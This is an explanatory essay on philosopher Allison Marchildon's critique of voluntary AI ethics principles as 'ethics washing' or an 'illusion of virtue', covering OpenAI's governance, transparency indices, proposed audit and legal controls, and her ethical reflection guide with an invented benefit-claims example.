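# Allison Marchildon's critique of AI ethics principles and ethics washing

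## Who Allison Marchildon is and what the dispute over AI ethics principles is about

Allison Marchildon is a philosopher of applied ethics at the Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec. She studies how companies take on, or claim to take on, responsibilities toward society. Her earlier work dealt with fair trade and corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning a company's voluntary commitments to society beyond what the law requires. More recently she has criticized artificial intelligence (AI) ethics principles, which are short statements of values such as transparency or fairness. Companies, governments and other bodies have issued many of these statements since the late 2010s.

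The dispute is about what publishing a list of AI ethics principles achieves. Hardly anyone involved objects to the values listed, such as transparency and fairness. A list may give citizens and legislators a standard to hold companies to, but it may also change nothing, or make a company look so responsible that nobody checks what it does. In *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*, a report on generative AI, Marchildon, Boine and colleagues (2024) credit such lists with making values explicit. They also warn that a company that talks about responsibility without practising it can gain trust and freedom to act that its conduct does not justify.

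### From fair trade to AI

Marchildon's early work was in public administration. In *Éthique et politique*, Boisvert names her as coordinator of the Laboratoire d'éthique publique, a research group at Quebec's school of public administration. She was also a researcher on *Raisonnement éthique dans un contexte de marge de manœuvre accrue* (Boisvert, Legault and colleagues, 2003), a study of ethical reasoning conducted for the province's Treasury Board secretariat. Her doctoral thesis, which she completed at the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2011, was instead about companies, with bio-engineering as the case study.

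That case also supplied the evidence for her main article on corporate power, *Corporate responsibility or corporate power?* (Marchildon, 2016). The article uses a "public problems" framework, a way of studying how a situation comes to count as a matter for public action, who gets to define it and who gets the job of solving it. Marchildon argues that CSR, usually seen as the socially acceptable way for businesses to deal with the harms they cause, is contentious because it gives corporations a larger part in defining public problems and choosing the remedies. Critics of this arrangement think it may secure corporate power when it ought to offset it. Marchildon adds that the arrangement does not match how most of the social actors involved think power and responsibility should be shared. Her finding concerns one fiercely contested industry, so applying it to AI requires further argument.

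Marchildon also studied fair trade, a different kind of voluntary scheme. According to a 2025 speaker biography, *Allison Marchildon*, she did field studies in Guatemala, Ecuador, Peru and France, comparing forms of fair trade governance and their effects on the empowerment of small producers. Fair trade standards are private rather than state-imposed, but certified producers face outside inspection, which most AI charters lack.

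Her unease with lists also has a philosophical basis. Ouedraogo (2025) quotes a 2017 work in which Marchildon, André Lacroix and Luc Bégin treat ethics as a reflective practice that people apply to all modes of social regulation, such as law and custom, rather than as one of those modes. On that view, a code of principles is also something to think about critically, and adopting one does not yet amount to doing ethics.

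Marchildon's work on AI was based at Obvia, a Quebec-based research network on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. She and Bryn Williams-Jones co-led its ethics, governance and democracy group from the network's founding in 2019. Obvia has since thanked both as outgoing leads and named Emmanuelle Marceau and Hazar Haidar to succeed them. Obvia's yearly overview, *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l’intelligence artificielle*, lists Marchildon, Williams-Jones and Aliya Affdal as heads of the group in its 2025 edition, and Affdal, Haidar and Marceau in its 2026 edition.

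### How the principles multiplied

The standard count comes from *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), for which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents, 88 percent of them dated after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other value, and no value appeared in all 84. The researchers also found that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant and how to act on it.

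Companies wrote 19 of the 84 lists and government agencies wrote 18. Universities, professional societies and international organisations produced most of the rest. Fewer than a quarter came from the firms that critics usually have in mind, although those firms build most of the AI systems.

The 2019 figure is now out of date. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues analysed 200 guidelines in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), but they used different selection rules, so the two numbers can't be compared to calculate a rate of growth. Practical aids have multiplied too. Marchildon and colleagues point to a catalogue of close to 700 tools and criteria for trustworthy AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also cite the voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI that Canada's industry department issued in 2023.

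Quebec's own contribution is the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. The Université de Montréal launched the project in November 2017 and published the final text in December 2018, after a public consultation with more than 500 participants. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the work. The ten principles are:

- well-being
- respect for autonomy
- protection of privacy and intimacy
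- solidarity
- democratic participation
- equity
- inclusion of diversity
- prudence
- responsibility
- sustainable development

Each heading includes more specific requirements. Under democratic participation, AI systems must be open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. Under prudence, the people who develop AI must anticipate harmful consequences as far as they can and take steps to avoid them. These requirements are fairly demanding, and a company could plainly fail to meet them.

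People and organisations sign the Montreal Declaration voluntarily, and no authority checks whether they follow it or can fine them if they don't. Binding rules, by contrast, are legal duties backed by an authority that can inspect and punish. Marchildon and colleagues think that charters and declarations in general have had limited effect because they are voluntary. They still judge the conduct of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, against the Montreal Declaration.

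Marchildon writes her criticism from inside the community that produces texts like the Declaration. She and Dilhac co-wrote a 2023 Obvia publication on AI ethics with others. At an Obvia symposium in February 2023, Dilhac chaired a panel on the move from principles to norms, and Marchildon chaired one on the problems and challenges of normative initiatives for AI.

### What "ethics washing" means

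Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible without changing practice, often to weaken the case for regulation. The term comes from "greenwashing", in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that it does not act on. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, helped bring the term "ethics washing" into academic use with a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

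The term "ethics washing" spread in 2019. That April, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, published a newspaper article titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". He accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to delay effective laws. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab, writing in the *Boston Globe*, preferred the term "machinewashing". Google gave critics an example that spring when it announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later amid protests over its membership.

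People who use the term may be making any of three complaints, and these need different evidence.

One is insincerity, meaning that the company does not mean what it professes. This is an accusation about motives, which outsiders can rarely prove. Internal messages would help, as would a record of executives promising one thing in public and ordering another in private. A large company may also have no single motive, since the people who draft its principles and those who set its launch dates can want different things.

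Another complaint is lack of effect, whatever a company's motives. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade take up the worry that corporate ethics offices are merely symbolic. They argue that an office is more than symbolic if it has power within the organisation. A sincere company can fail this test by hiring well-meaning ethicists whom nobody has to listen to.

When principles are vague, it is hard to tell that they have had no effect. In the law chapter of the 2025 overview from Obvia, Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sébastien Gambs describe how, when a norm has no fixed meaning, a company can "cheat" by picking the measure of fairness that suits it. Suppose a hiring program has to be fair to men and women. One measure is whether it selects the same share of each group. Another is whether it is equally likely to select a qualified man and a qualified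 woman. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the groups, a program that does well on one measure will often do badly on the other. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can then truthfully report that its system is fair.

The third complaint, which Wagner and Metzinger mostly had in mind, is that voluntary ethics obstructs law by letting companies tell legislators they are already dealing with the problem. This could be true even of a sincere company whose ethics office works well, since a good voluntary record is the best argument against a statute. It is also the hardest of the three complaints to prove. A critic can use lobbying records to show what a company asked for, but must also show that a law would otherwise have passed, or passed in a stronger form.

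"Ethics washing" is a fair name for the subject Marchildon writes about, but it is not her own term. When she and her colleagues discuss corporate talk of responsibility, they write of an "illusion de vertu", an illusion of virtue. "Ethics washing" appears in their bibliography, in the title of a 2020 article by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. In the 2025 overview, Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs use the French equivalent, "blanchiment éthique", but it does not appear in the chapter by Marchildon, Williams-Jones and Affdal.

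The choice of words matters somewhat, because an audience can be under an illusion of virtue without anyone having lied. Marchildon and colleagues describe some talk of responsibility as essentially performative, but they attribute the risk more to AI companies' business model and the economic system they operate in than to anyone's bad character. Their argument rests mainly on the talk's lack of effect and on the greater freedom companies gain in dealing with regulators, so proof that a particular executive was sincere would not refute it.

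### Marchildon's texts on the subject

Marchildon has not written a single book-length treatment of AI ethics principles. The position has to be put together from work on CSR and ethical competence, two talks, and several collective publications:

- 2016, sole author: *Corporate responsibility or corporate power?*, in the *Journal of Political Power*.
- 2017, sole author: *Le pouvoir de déployer la compétence éthique* ("The power to deploy ethical competence"), in the journal *Éthique publique*.
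- 2017, with Lacroix and Bégin: the work on ethics as a reflective practice.
- 2019: *Éthique et certifications de commerce équitable*, on fair trade certification as control and as empowerment, in an issue of *Éthique publique* that she co-edited.
- August 2021: a talk at a Université de Sherbrooke symposium on neural interfaces, about the ethical issues in developing new technologies and bringing them into society.
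- June 2023: a talk entitled "Ethics and AI: from Discourse to Practice", in the responsible AI track of the Canadian AI conference at McGill University.
- 2023, with Lyse Langlois, Dilhac, Jim Dratwa, Thierry Ménissier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Daniel Weinstock and Bégin: *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA*, for Obvia.
- January 2024, with ten co-authors: *Un an après l’arrivée de ChatGPT*.
- 2025, with Williams-Jones and Affdal: the ethics chapter of Obvia's yearly overview, on AI in health care.

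The January 2024 report contains the fullest statement of the argument. Marchildon wrote it with ten others and is listed first. Dave Anctil, Sylvain Auclair and Andréane Sabourin Laflamme teach philosophy, Céline Castets-Renard and Claire Boine work in law, Philip Jackson is a psychologist, and Christine Balagué is a management scholar. The other three are Langlois, who was then Obvia's director general, Félix-Arnaud Morin-Bertrand of Obvia's research staff, and Antoine Boudreau LeBlanc, a scientist in residence at Quebec's cybersecurity ministry. Besides ethics principles, the report covers the technology, work, education, and legislation in Canada and Europe. The credits don't show who wrote which chapter. But the report cites Marchildon's own 2016 and 2017 articles for the claim that ethical talk can give companies extra power, so that part of the argument rests on research she did before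 ChatGPT existed.

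## Why Marchildon thinks statements of principle fall short

Marchildon's main worry about AI ethics principles is how they affect the people a company wants to reassure. Marchildon and colleagues explain it in the part of their January 2024 report on how companies sell generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI companies understood that they could not sell their products without promising to act responsibly, so they adopted the language of "responsible AI" from the start.
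2. Constant talk of ethics, social responsibility and the common good creates an aura of morality around a company.
3. The public and policymakers warm to the company and may see it as more legitimate. They trust it more and watch it less.
4. The company gains room for manoeuvre in what it sells, in how it behaves and in its dealings with regulators.

They call this trap the "illusion of virtue." They write that such talk has the potential to give companies extra power, not that it always does. They think this extra power is a particular problem when a company's practice does not match its talk. Such a company would enjoy the same trust as one that kept its promises, without having earned it.

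Marchildon and colleagues begin by arguing that AI companies accepted without hesitation that they had wide social responsibilities, whereas companies in fields such as bioengineering and nanotechnology were still resisting the idea barely twenty years earlier. Bioengineering is the field Marchildon knows best, and her research on it is the main support for the claim that ethical talk brings power.

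### What the research on corporate responsibility supports

In 2004, Marchildon was already wary of both voluntary commitments and legislation. Tremblay and Rolland (2004), in *Responsabilité sociale d’entreprise et finance responsable*, summarise her contribution to that volume as a dilemma: once the law defines a responsibility, it becomes an obligation that companies can find ways around, but if companies define their own responsibilities, they may do the minimum.

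Two years later she compared what biotechnology companies offered with what their critics found lacking, and found a gap. Legault (2007) describes the method in *Bio-ingénierie et responsabilité sociale*. Marchildon first drew from the management literature the voluntary measures that companies should adopt: codes of conduct, social indicators and ethical audits, and dialogue with stakeholders (everyone a company's activity may affect). She then examined the websites of large biotechnology companies to see how they fitted this pattern, and those of their critics to see what was still missing.

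Legault was not surprised by the gap, given how irreconcilable the arguments for and against genetic modification are. His remark suggests that part of the gap may reflect a disagreement about the products themselves. Someone who thinks nobody should make transgenic animals will find any code of conduct for making them inadequate, however faithfully a company follows it.

In her 2016 article, Marchildon goes beyond the shortcomings of CSR to describe how it gives companies power by letting them help define public problems. The 2024 report describes a different source of power, where a company gains freedom because its audience becomes less watchful. The two can occur together, since an AI company that legislators trust is well placed to tell them which risks deserve a law. But evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

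The 2016 findings fit the illusion of virtue rather awkwardly, since most social actors disagreed with how CSR distributes power. A preliminary study of the same industry by Joël Monzée, reported by Legault, had similar results. Monzée interviewed twenty people, including researchers, regulators and members of groups representing the public, and they clearly favoured outside regulation over self-regulation. They had heard companies talk about responsibility and remained wary. Perhaps the biotechnology companies adopted this language too late, after the public had learned to distrust them, and AI companies avoided that mistake. That would reconcile the findings with the argument, but the older research cannot test this hypothesis about AI.

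The report also cites Marchildon's 2017 article on the power to deploy ethical competence, which is the ability to think through a hard situation and not just apply rules to it. She developed related ideas with Lacroix and Bégin in a joint work that year. In passages quoted by Ouedraogo and Samandoulgou in *Éthique et rapports de pouvoir en milieu de travail* (2025), the three philosophers argue that all members of an organisation, not only managers, exercise power to varying degrees. They approve of "power with", which people share so that they can take everyone's needs into account. This helps explain why trust matters so much in the later argument, because if power depends on relations between people, a company's freedom depends partly on what others let it do. But the 2017 work is about workplaces and does not measure how the public responds to corporate promises.

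### Why a social mission is no protection

Marchildon and colleagues blame the business model and the economic system more than anyone's character because developing generative AI takes capital that only a few companies have. Large companies often buy small ones as soon as their technology looks marketable, and the founders and researchers then have to give up some of their original aims. Citing a newspaper report, Marchildon and colleagues note that Canadian researchers produce most of Canada's AI innovations but foreign companies, mainly Microsoft and IBM, hold most of the patents.

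OpenAI is a good test of this explanation because it started with unusual protection against commercial pressure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion and reportedly held 49 percent of the subsidiary.

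Marchildon and colleagues doubt that OpenAI could pursue its mission alongside Microsoft. They point out that Microsoft disbanded its "ethics and society" team, whose job was to anticipate the effects of new products, while its leadership was pushing to release AI quickly. (Microsoft did keep a separate Office of Responsible AI.) They also object to the name of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, because it suggests that the professional stays in control and, in their view, hides how much mental work the software will take over.

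On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, objected that the board should have consulted him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors who had initiated his dismissal left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Marchildon and colleagues see the seat as another sign of Microsoft's growing power. They also report a theory, popular with commentators at the time, that cautious directors had tried to restrain a chief executive who wanted to move quickly.

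Later events support only part of this account. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and did not publish it in full, but the finding still counts against the theory that the conflict was between caution and speed. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. The more general point about power is better supported. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not uphold the decision against the main investor and a staff who were free to leave.

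In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors and received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 percent, a smaller share than the one reported in 2023. The mission therefore still has legal standing. But as Marchildon and colleagues would have predicted, OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' profits in order to raise more capital. The cap was the feature that had most clearly set it apart from an ordinary company.

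They conclude that self-regulation is generally not enough, even when the company is small and has a social mission. They mention that Altman had mused in an interview about AI "breaking" capitalism, but OpenAI still needed investors.

### OpenAI measured against the charters

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its makers intend. Marchildon and colleagues consider this a new name for an old question, because someone still has to choose the values. They think the choice belongs above all to the people generative AI will affect, which means all of society. They also apply the word to companies. A chatbot could behave just as its developers want even if they built and sold it in ways that violated values the public cares about.

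Marchildon and colleagues argue that companies serious about alignment don't have to work out society's values from scratch, because ethics charters already state them. These charters, they say, also include the perspectives of people outside the industry, in some cases after public consultation. They think developers should treat the charters as an essential guide, and they use them to judge OpenAI on four counts.

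**Democratic participation.** Marchildon and colleagues criticise OpenAI for speaking often about alignment while staying vague about which values it had in mind, who had chosen them and how it checked the results. They say it asked for trust when it could have invited stakeholders to assess its safeguards. This is a little too harsh. In May 2023 OpenAI had offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. In May 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should respond, so outsiders can now read and criticise the rules. But OpenAI still decides what goes into them, and consultation is much weaker than the democratic control that the Montreal Declaration requires.

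**Transparency.** OpenAI initially promised to share its work, and Marchildon and colleagues see the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as the end of open-sourcing at the company. They quote Altman as saying that openness had been a mistake, but it was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said this, in an interview with James Vincent of *The Verge*. The retreat had begun by 2020, when OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already written that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. A company that writes its own principles can include exceptions like this, which is a good reason to use a standard that somebody else wrote.

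OpenAI has partly reversed course. Altman said in January 2025 that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" over open source. In August, it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI did not release their training data, and it kept its most capable models closed.

Marchildon and colleagues cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover topics such as training data, labour, computing power and how people use a model. OpenAI scored 47 percent in the first edition, in October 2023. This was a poor result, though most of the ten companies did worse and the average was 37 percent. Marchildon and colleagues acknowledge that the other leading developers had the same failing.

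The average rose to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. OpenAI's score went from 49 to 35 over the same period. Bommasani and colleagues had made some criteria more demanding by then, so the fall does not reflect changes in behaviour alone. The spread within the 2025 edition is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies in the same economic system can evidently choose to disclose much more or much less. The business model could still be part of the explanation, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do, but "the system" alone cannot explain the whole difference.

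Marchildon and colleagues think OpenAI released ChatGPT too hastily to meet the Montreal Declaration's principle of prudence. They cite Gillian Hadfield, a former adviser to the company, who also thought the release was rushed. They argue that OpenAI had not properly assessed the risks to intellectual property or the spread of false information, and had thought even less about deeper and possibly irreversible effects on work and learning.

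Altman's answer to this, in March 2023, was that no company can foresee every effect of a new technology in the laboratory, so it has to release its products and make mistakes "while the stakes are low". Feedback from many users would reveal problems that a small team would miss. He added that OpenAI's competitors might not put the same safety limits on their systems.

Marchildon and colleagues concede that nobody can predict all the effects of an innovation, but argue that a developer must still anticipate enough of them to meet the OECD's safety principle. Under that principle, an AI system should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions. Taking safety seriously will slow innovation, and they think OpenAI was unwilling to accept the delay.

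The reply is sound, but it does not establish how much anticipation is enough. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, with help from outside experts. Whether that was adequate depends on what the testers looked for. Testing can show whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, but it reveals little about what happens to schools when every pupil has a machine that writes essays. Altman has a point that we can learn this only through use. His claim that the stakes were low is the weak part of his defence, because OpenAI made that judgment on behalf of teachers and workers without asking them.

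**Well-being.** OpenAI promises benefits for everyone, but Marchildon and colleagues point to the people who may lose their jobs or face worse working conditions. They also cite Billy Perrigo's 2023 investigation for *Time* into the Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour, at considerable risk of trauma. The workers, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. The filter helped make ChatGPT look responsible, but users could not tell from its polite answers who had done this work.

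### The contrast with Anthropic

Marchildon and colleagues contrast OpenAI's approach to safety with that of its competitor Anthropic, which they say chose not to speed up the global AI race while the risks were so uncertain. Anthropic did keep an early version of its chatbot, Claude, from the public in 2022, but it started selling Claude in March 2023, ten months before the report came out. Amazon and Google promised it billions of dollars that autumn. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3, which it advertised as outperforming GPT-4, and it has since become one of the leaders of the race.

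The contrast was therefore accurate about a decision in 2022 but has not remained true of the company. Anthropic also scored below OpenAI on openness when the report appeared, with 36 in the 2023 transparency index, although it was ahead by 2025, with 46. Its course fits the report's theory well, since Anthropic too had a safety mission and needed a great deal of capital. Marchildon and colleagues might also have been more suspicious of Anthropic's restraint, which outsiders knew about largely from Anthropic itself.

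### Did the words make anyone less vigilant?

The OpenAI case shows a gap between what the company said and what it did, though a somewhat narrower one than Marchildon and colleagues describe. The illusion of virtue also requires that people trusted OpenAI because of what it said and watched it less as a result. The report contains no evidence of either, such as a survey of what the public thought of OpenAI's promises or an example of a regulator who dropped an inquiry because of them.

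Some of the report's own material suggests the opposite. Few companies of OpenAI's age have had so much official attention. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Congress questioned Altman. European legislators rewrote their draft AI law because ChatGPT had shown that the draft did not fit generative AI. The Canadian government proposed changes to its own bill, and authors sued over copyright.

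Marchildon and colleagues could answer that the attention would have been greater, or come sooner, if Altman had not seemed so willing to cooperate. He told Congress that it should regulate AI as long as it did not hold back innovation, and a legislator who hears that from a chief executive may well let him help choose the rules. This is plausible, and close to what Marchildon argued about CSR in 2016. But one case cannot confirm it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet about ethics. In a better test, researchers would show people the same company with and without a statement of principles, then ask how much they trust it and how closely they want the state to supervise it.

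Public promises can also increase scrutiny. In February 2023 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, complained that a company created to be open and nonprofit had become closed and profit-seeking. His complaint had force because OpenAI had put the word "open" in its name. Marchildon and colleagues similarly quote the charters against the company. They advise the public and policymakers to ask whether the company has put each promise into practice and whether outsiders can get the information to check. That advice is reasonable even if the illusion of virtue is weak, because a gap between words and conduct is enough to justify scrutiny. The stronger claim, that the promises themselves leave the public less protected, needs evidence about how audiences respond to them, which the OpenAI case does not provide.

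## What Marchildon proposes in place of lists of principles

In the last part of the January 2024 report, Marchildon and colleagues keep lists of principles as one element in a larger set of measures, and they advise against looking for a single solution to every problem AI raises. They divide the measures by function. Some control what companies and other organisations do, through law, audits, sanctions and certification. Others build capacity ("capacitation" in French) by giving people and organisations the knowledge, skills and opportunities to think about AI and influence it.

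Neither function can replace the other. A regulator can punish a company for breaking a rule, but somebody must first notice the harm and argue for the rule. Well-informed citizens can do that, but they can't fine a company that breaks the rule.

The report has seven lines of action. The first three are for control and the other four for building capacity:

1. Legal rules recognised nationally and internationally
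2. Governance structures that can change as AI changes
3. Mandatory audits and accountability for companies that produce AI
4. Use of recognised ethical charters and tools
5. Ethics as a process, not a list of principles
6. Skills that let more people take part in discussions about AI
7. Citizen participation in judging and steering AI systems

### Law, audit and sanctions

Existing law applies to AI, but Marchildon and colleagues think it is poorly suited to the technology. They want mandatory measures to anticipate and reduce risks to safety, health and fundamental rights, with particular attention to vulnerable people. They also want courts to be able to impose civil and criminal penalties, and an administrative authority to have its own power to impose sanctions, because administrative sanctions are easier to apply. They considered the AI and data commissioner proposed in Canada's AI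 bill, which lapsed in 2025, too weak. The commissioner would have been too close to the industry minister, with no defined resources and no power to impose penalties.

To administer the new rules, Marchildon and her colleagues would start with existing Quebec bodies, such as the commissions for access to information and human rights and the consumer protection office. They also suggest exploring laws written with the help of those who must obey them. This is surprising from Marchildon, because AI companies would then help write AI law, and in 2016 she criticized the power that companies gain through corporate social responsibility. They want all stakeholders involved but don't explain how to keep the richest from dominating.

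The proposals on audit and accountability are the most direct answer to the failings of self-regulation. As Marchildon and colleagues see it, AI companies have almost complete freedom to release products whose effects nobody yet knows, sometimes while still developing them. Rules about the technology alone would leave that freedom largely intact, so they want rules about the companies' conduct too:

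- The law should state clearly what AI companies owe society, and companies should have to account for how they meet these obligations.
- An external, independent auditor should check foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many uses. The companies that market them should pay.
- When something goes wrong, an authority should be able to hold the company responsible quickly. Lawsuits alone are too slow and cumbersome.
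- Certification and technical standards, from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), should supplement the law.

Under these rules, a company's responsibilities would grow with its power and no longer depend on its executives' goodwill. Marchildon and colleagues draw this lesson from OpenAI. A chief executive's sincerity would also matter less, because the company would face the same audit either way.

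Marchildon and colleagues specify who pays the auditor but not who chooses it. If the company chooses, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract, a familiar problem in financial auditing. A regulator could avoid this by appointing the auditor and billing the company.

Certification is also less independent of the industry than it looks. In the law chapter of Obvia's 2025 overview, Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs describe a "double delegation", in which the law refers to technical standards and the standards refer to a company's internal documents. Obeying the law can then mean just producing the right paperwork. They also have doubts about the content of ISO's standards and how ISO writes them. If they are right, certification could again leave companies to regulate themselves.

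### Ethics as a process

Marchildon and colleagues describe ethics as a collaborative process of critical reflection, inquiry and evaluation that should continue from the first idea for an AI system through to its use in society. They cite talks Marchildon gave in 2021 and 2023 for this idea, so she presented it before the group did.

Marchildon and colleagues propose a process in which people examine a particular system and return to it as it changes, whereas a company can endorse a list of principles once, without telling its engineers. Participants ask from several points of view whether the system's likely effects would serve their values and the kind of society they want. They include developers, experts and everyone whom the system may affect, even indirectly. The discussions should take place in several settings at once, including government, companies, research and the public sphere,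 so that more people can join.

Marchildon and colleagues see this process as a complement to law. Before there is a law, or when an existing one seems inadequate, people can ask whether it is well founded and whether it needs reform. This kind of ethics can lead to stricter regulation, whereas critics of ethics washing fear that ethics will replace regulation. After legislators decide what to forbid, an organisation still has to decide which of the permitted uses are desirable, and it can develop assessment tools that suit its mission and values.

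They say less about ethics within the law. Quebec's Law 25, a 2021 reform of privacy law, is a plausible example. It requires organisations to assess how certain projects affect privacy. Someone in the organisation then has to judge whether an intrusion is proportionate to its purpose, which is partly an ethical judgment.

The other capacity-building measures support the process. Participants could start from recognised charters and tools rather than ones a company wrote for itself. Training would mostly help the public and regulators understand AI better, while developers would build ethical competence. Citizens would then help judge whether a system is socially acceptable. Marchildon and colleagues also want governments to keep funding public AI, so that some systems serve the public interest from the start.

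The proposal doesn't say who decides when participants disagree. Marchildon and colleagues allow for the conclusion that a system would not serve people's values, but they give nobody the power to stop it for that reason. Participation can also become a form of ethics washing. Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs complain that people too often use calls for participation to limit what the state does and to justify commercial projects.

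Marchildon and colleagues warn that if AI systems don't change in response, discussions and statements of values will look like empty talk and sham consultation, and will feed scepticism about AI. This is in tension with their account of the illusion of virtue, in which empty talk makes the public too trusting. Both could happen if people trust a company's promises at first and become cynical once they see through them. But the two effects need different remedies, and Marchildon and colleagues do not say in the report which is more common.

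### The reflection guide

Marchildon had already helped turn some of these ideas into a practical tool. *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) contains a questionnaire for teams that design, run or manage AI systems ("AIS"). An unnamed organisation had commissioned Obvia to develop a tool related to the Montreal Declaration. Obvia published an English translation of the guide in October 2025.

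The guide has 41 questions, grouped under the Declaration's ten principles. Privacy gets seven questions, well-being and autonomy get five each, and equity gets three. For each question, the team ticks one of six answers ("a lot", "somewhat", "very little", "no", "don't know" or "not applicable"), explains its choice and suggests improvements.

There is no total score or pass mark. Adding up the answers would make no sense, because "a lot" is a good answer when asked whether a system reduces inequality and a bad one when asked whether it could lead to discrimination. The useful part is what the team writes in its own words.

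### An invented example: sorting benefit claims

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to sort claims for a housing benefit. The system marks each claim "pay" or "possible fraud", and a clerk confirms the result. Claims marked as possible fraud wait eight weeks for an investigation. This example and its figures are invented. The project team works through the three questions on responsibility and one on democratic participation.

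On question 9.1, whether the team makes sure that humans ultimately make or validate the decisions, the team ticks "a lot" because a clerk confirms every result. It then has to explain its answer, and writes that clerks have about three minutes per claim, see the label without any reasons, and overrule it once in 200 cases. Written down, this looks more like a formality than a human decision. The team suggests showing clerks the reasons for each label and having a second person check a sample.

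**Question 9.2** is whether the system makes sure that humans are responsible for its decisions and recommendations. The team ticks "somewhat". The clerk's name is on the file, but the supplier chose the level of suspicion at which the system marks a claim as possible fraud, and nobody at the agency has approved that level. The team proposes that a named manager set the level and answer for it.

**Question 9.3: is there a procedure for tracing the parts of the system, especially if problems or legal action arise?** The team ticks "very little". The supplier updates the software without keeping the old versions, so the agency could not explain to a court why it delayed a claim last March. The team wants a new contract that requires the supplier to keep records.

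The team ticks "no" for question 5.3, which asks whether citizens can deliberate on the social parameters, objectives and limits of the system's use. In its explanation, the team notes that 900 of every 1,000 claims marked as possible fraud are legitimate. The agency therefore makes nine honest claimants wait for each dishonest one it catches. Whether that is acceptable is a political question, and so far only the supplier has answered it. The team suggests a panel that includes claimants.

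The exercise revealed a nominal safeguard, a decision nobody is responsible for, missing records and a hidden political choice. A team that had only endorsed the principle of responsibility could have missed all four. But the guide doesn't require anyone to act on the answers. The director can file the form away and do nothing, and the team can tick "not applicable" for question 5.3 without anyone objecting. A claimant who has waited eight weeks for no reason gets no compensation and no right to see the form.

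The claimant would need the other half of the 2024 proposals, under which an auditor could demand the record of how often clerks overrule the system and an authority could order the agency to stop using the system. Law 25 already gives people some rights when a public body makes a decision exclusively by automated means, including the chance to put their case to a staff member who can review the decision. The agency could argue that these rights don't apply because a clerk confirms each result. The team's answer to question 9.1 would be good evidence against that argument, but only if a regulator or court obtained it.

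### Is the guide just another list?

The guide has much in common with the lists Marchildon criticises. It is voluntary, it is organised around ten principles, and the team assesses its own work. An agency could announce that it had completed an ethics guide and gain the undeserved trust that the 2024 report warns of.

The best reply is that Marchildon never objected to principles as a starting point for thought. Her 2017 work with Lacroix and Bégin describes ethics as a reflective practice that people apply to norms, and answering the guide's open questions requires some of that practice. Marcoux (2023) takes a similar view in *L'éthique de l'IA comme pratique*, a conference abstract on health care. She proposes studying AI ethics as something people do, by looking at how they work out and share the ethical meaning of AI when it arrives in their organisation. The 2024 report adds that ethical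 tools should work alongside law and not replace it. On that view, the guide should not be blamed for lacking sanctions, because providing them is the role of law.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the guide's value depend on controls that mostly do not exist yet. It also doesn't excuse two faults in the guide itself. First, the project team answers the questions, although ethics as a process is supposed to include the people the system affects. Second, the follow-up questions are all about improving the system or reducing its risks. None is about whether to build it, a question that reflection from the first idea onward should allow.

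Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux intended the guide to evolve constantly with its users' needs and experience. But the English edition is a translation of the 2021 text and has no questions specific to generative AI, which became widely used after they wrote the guide.

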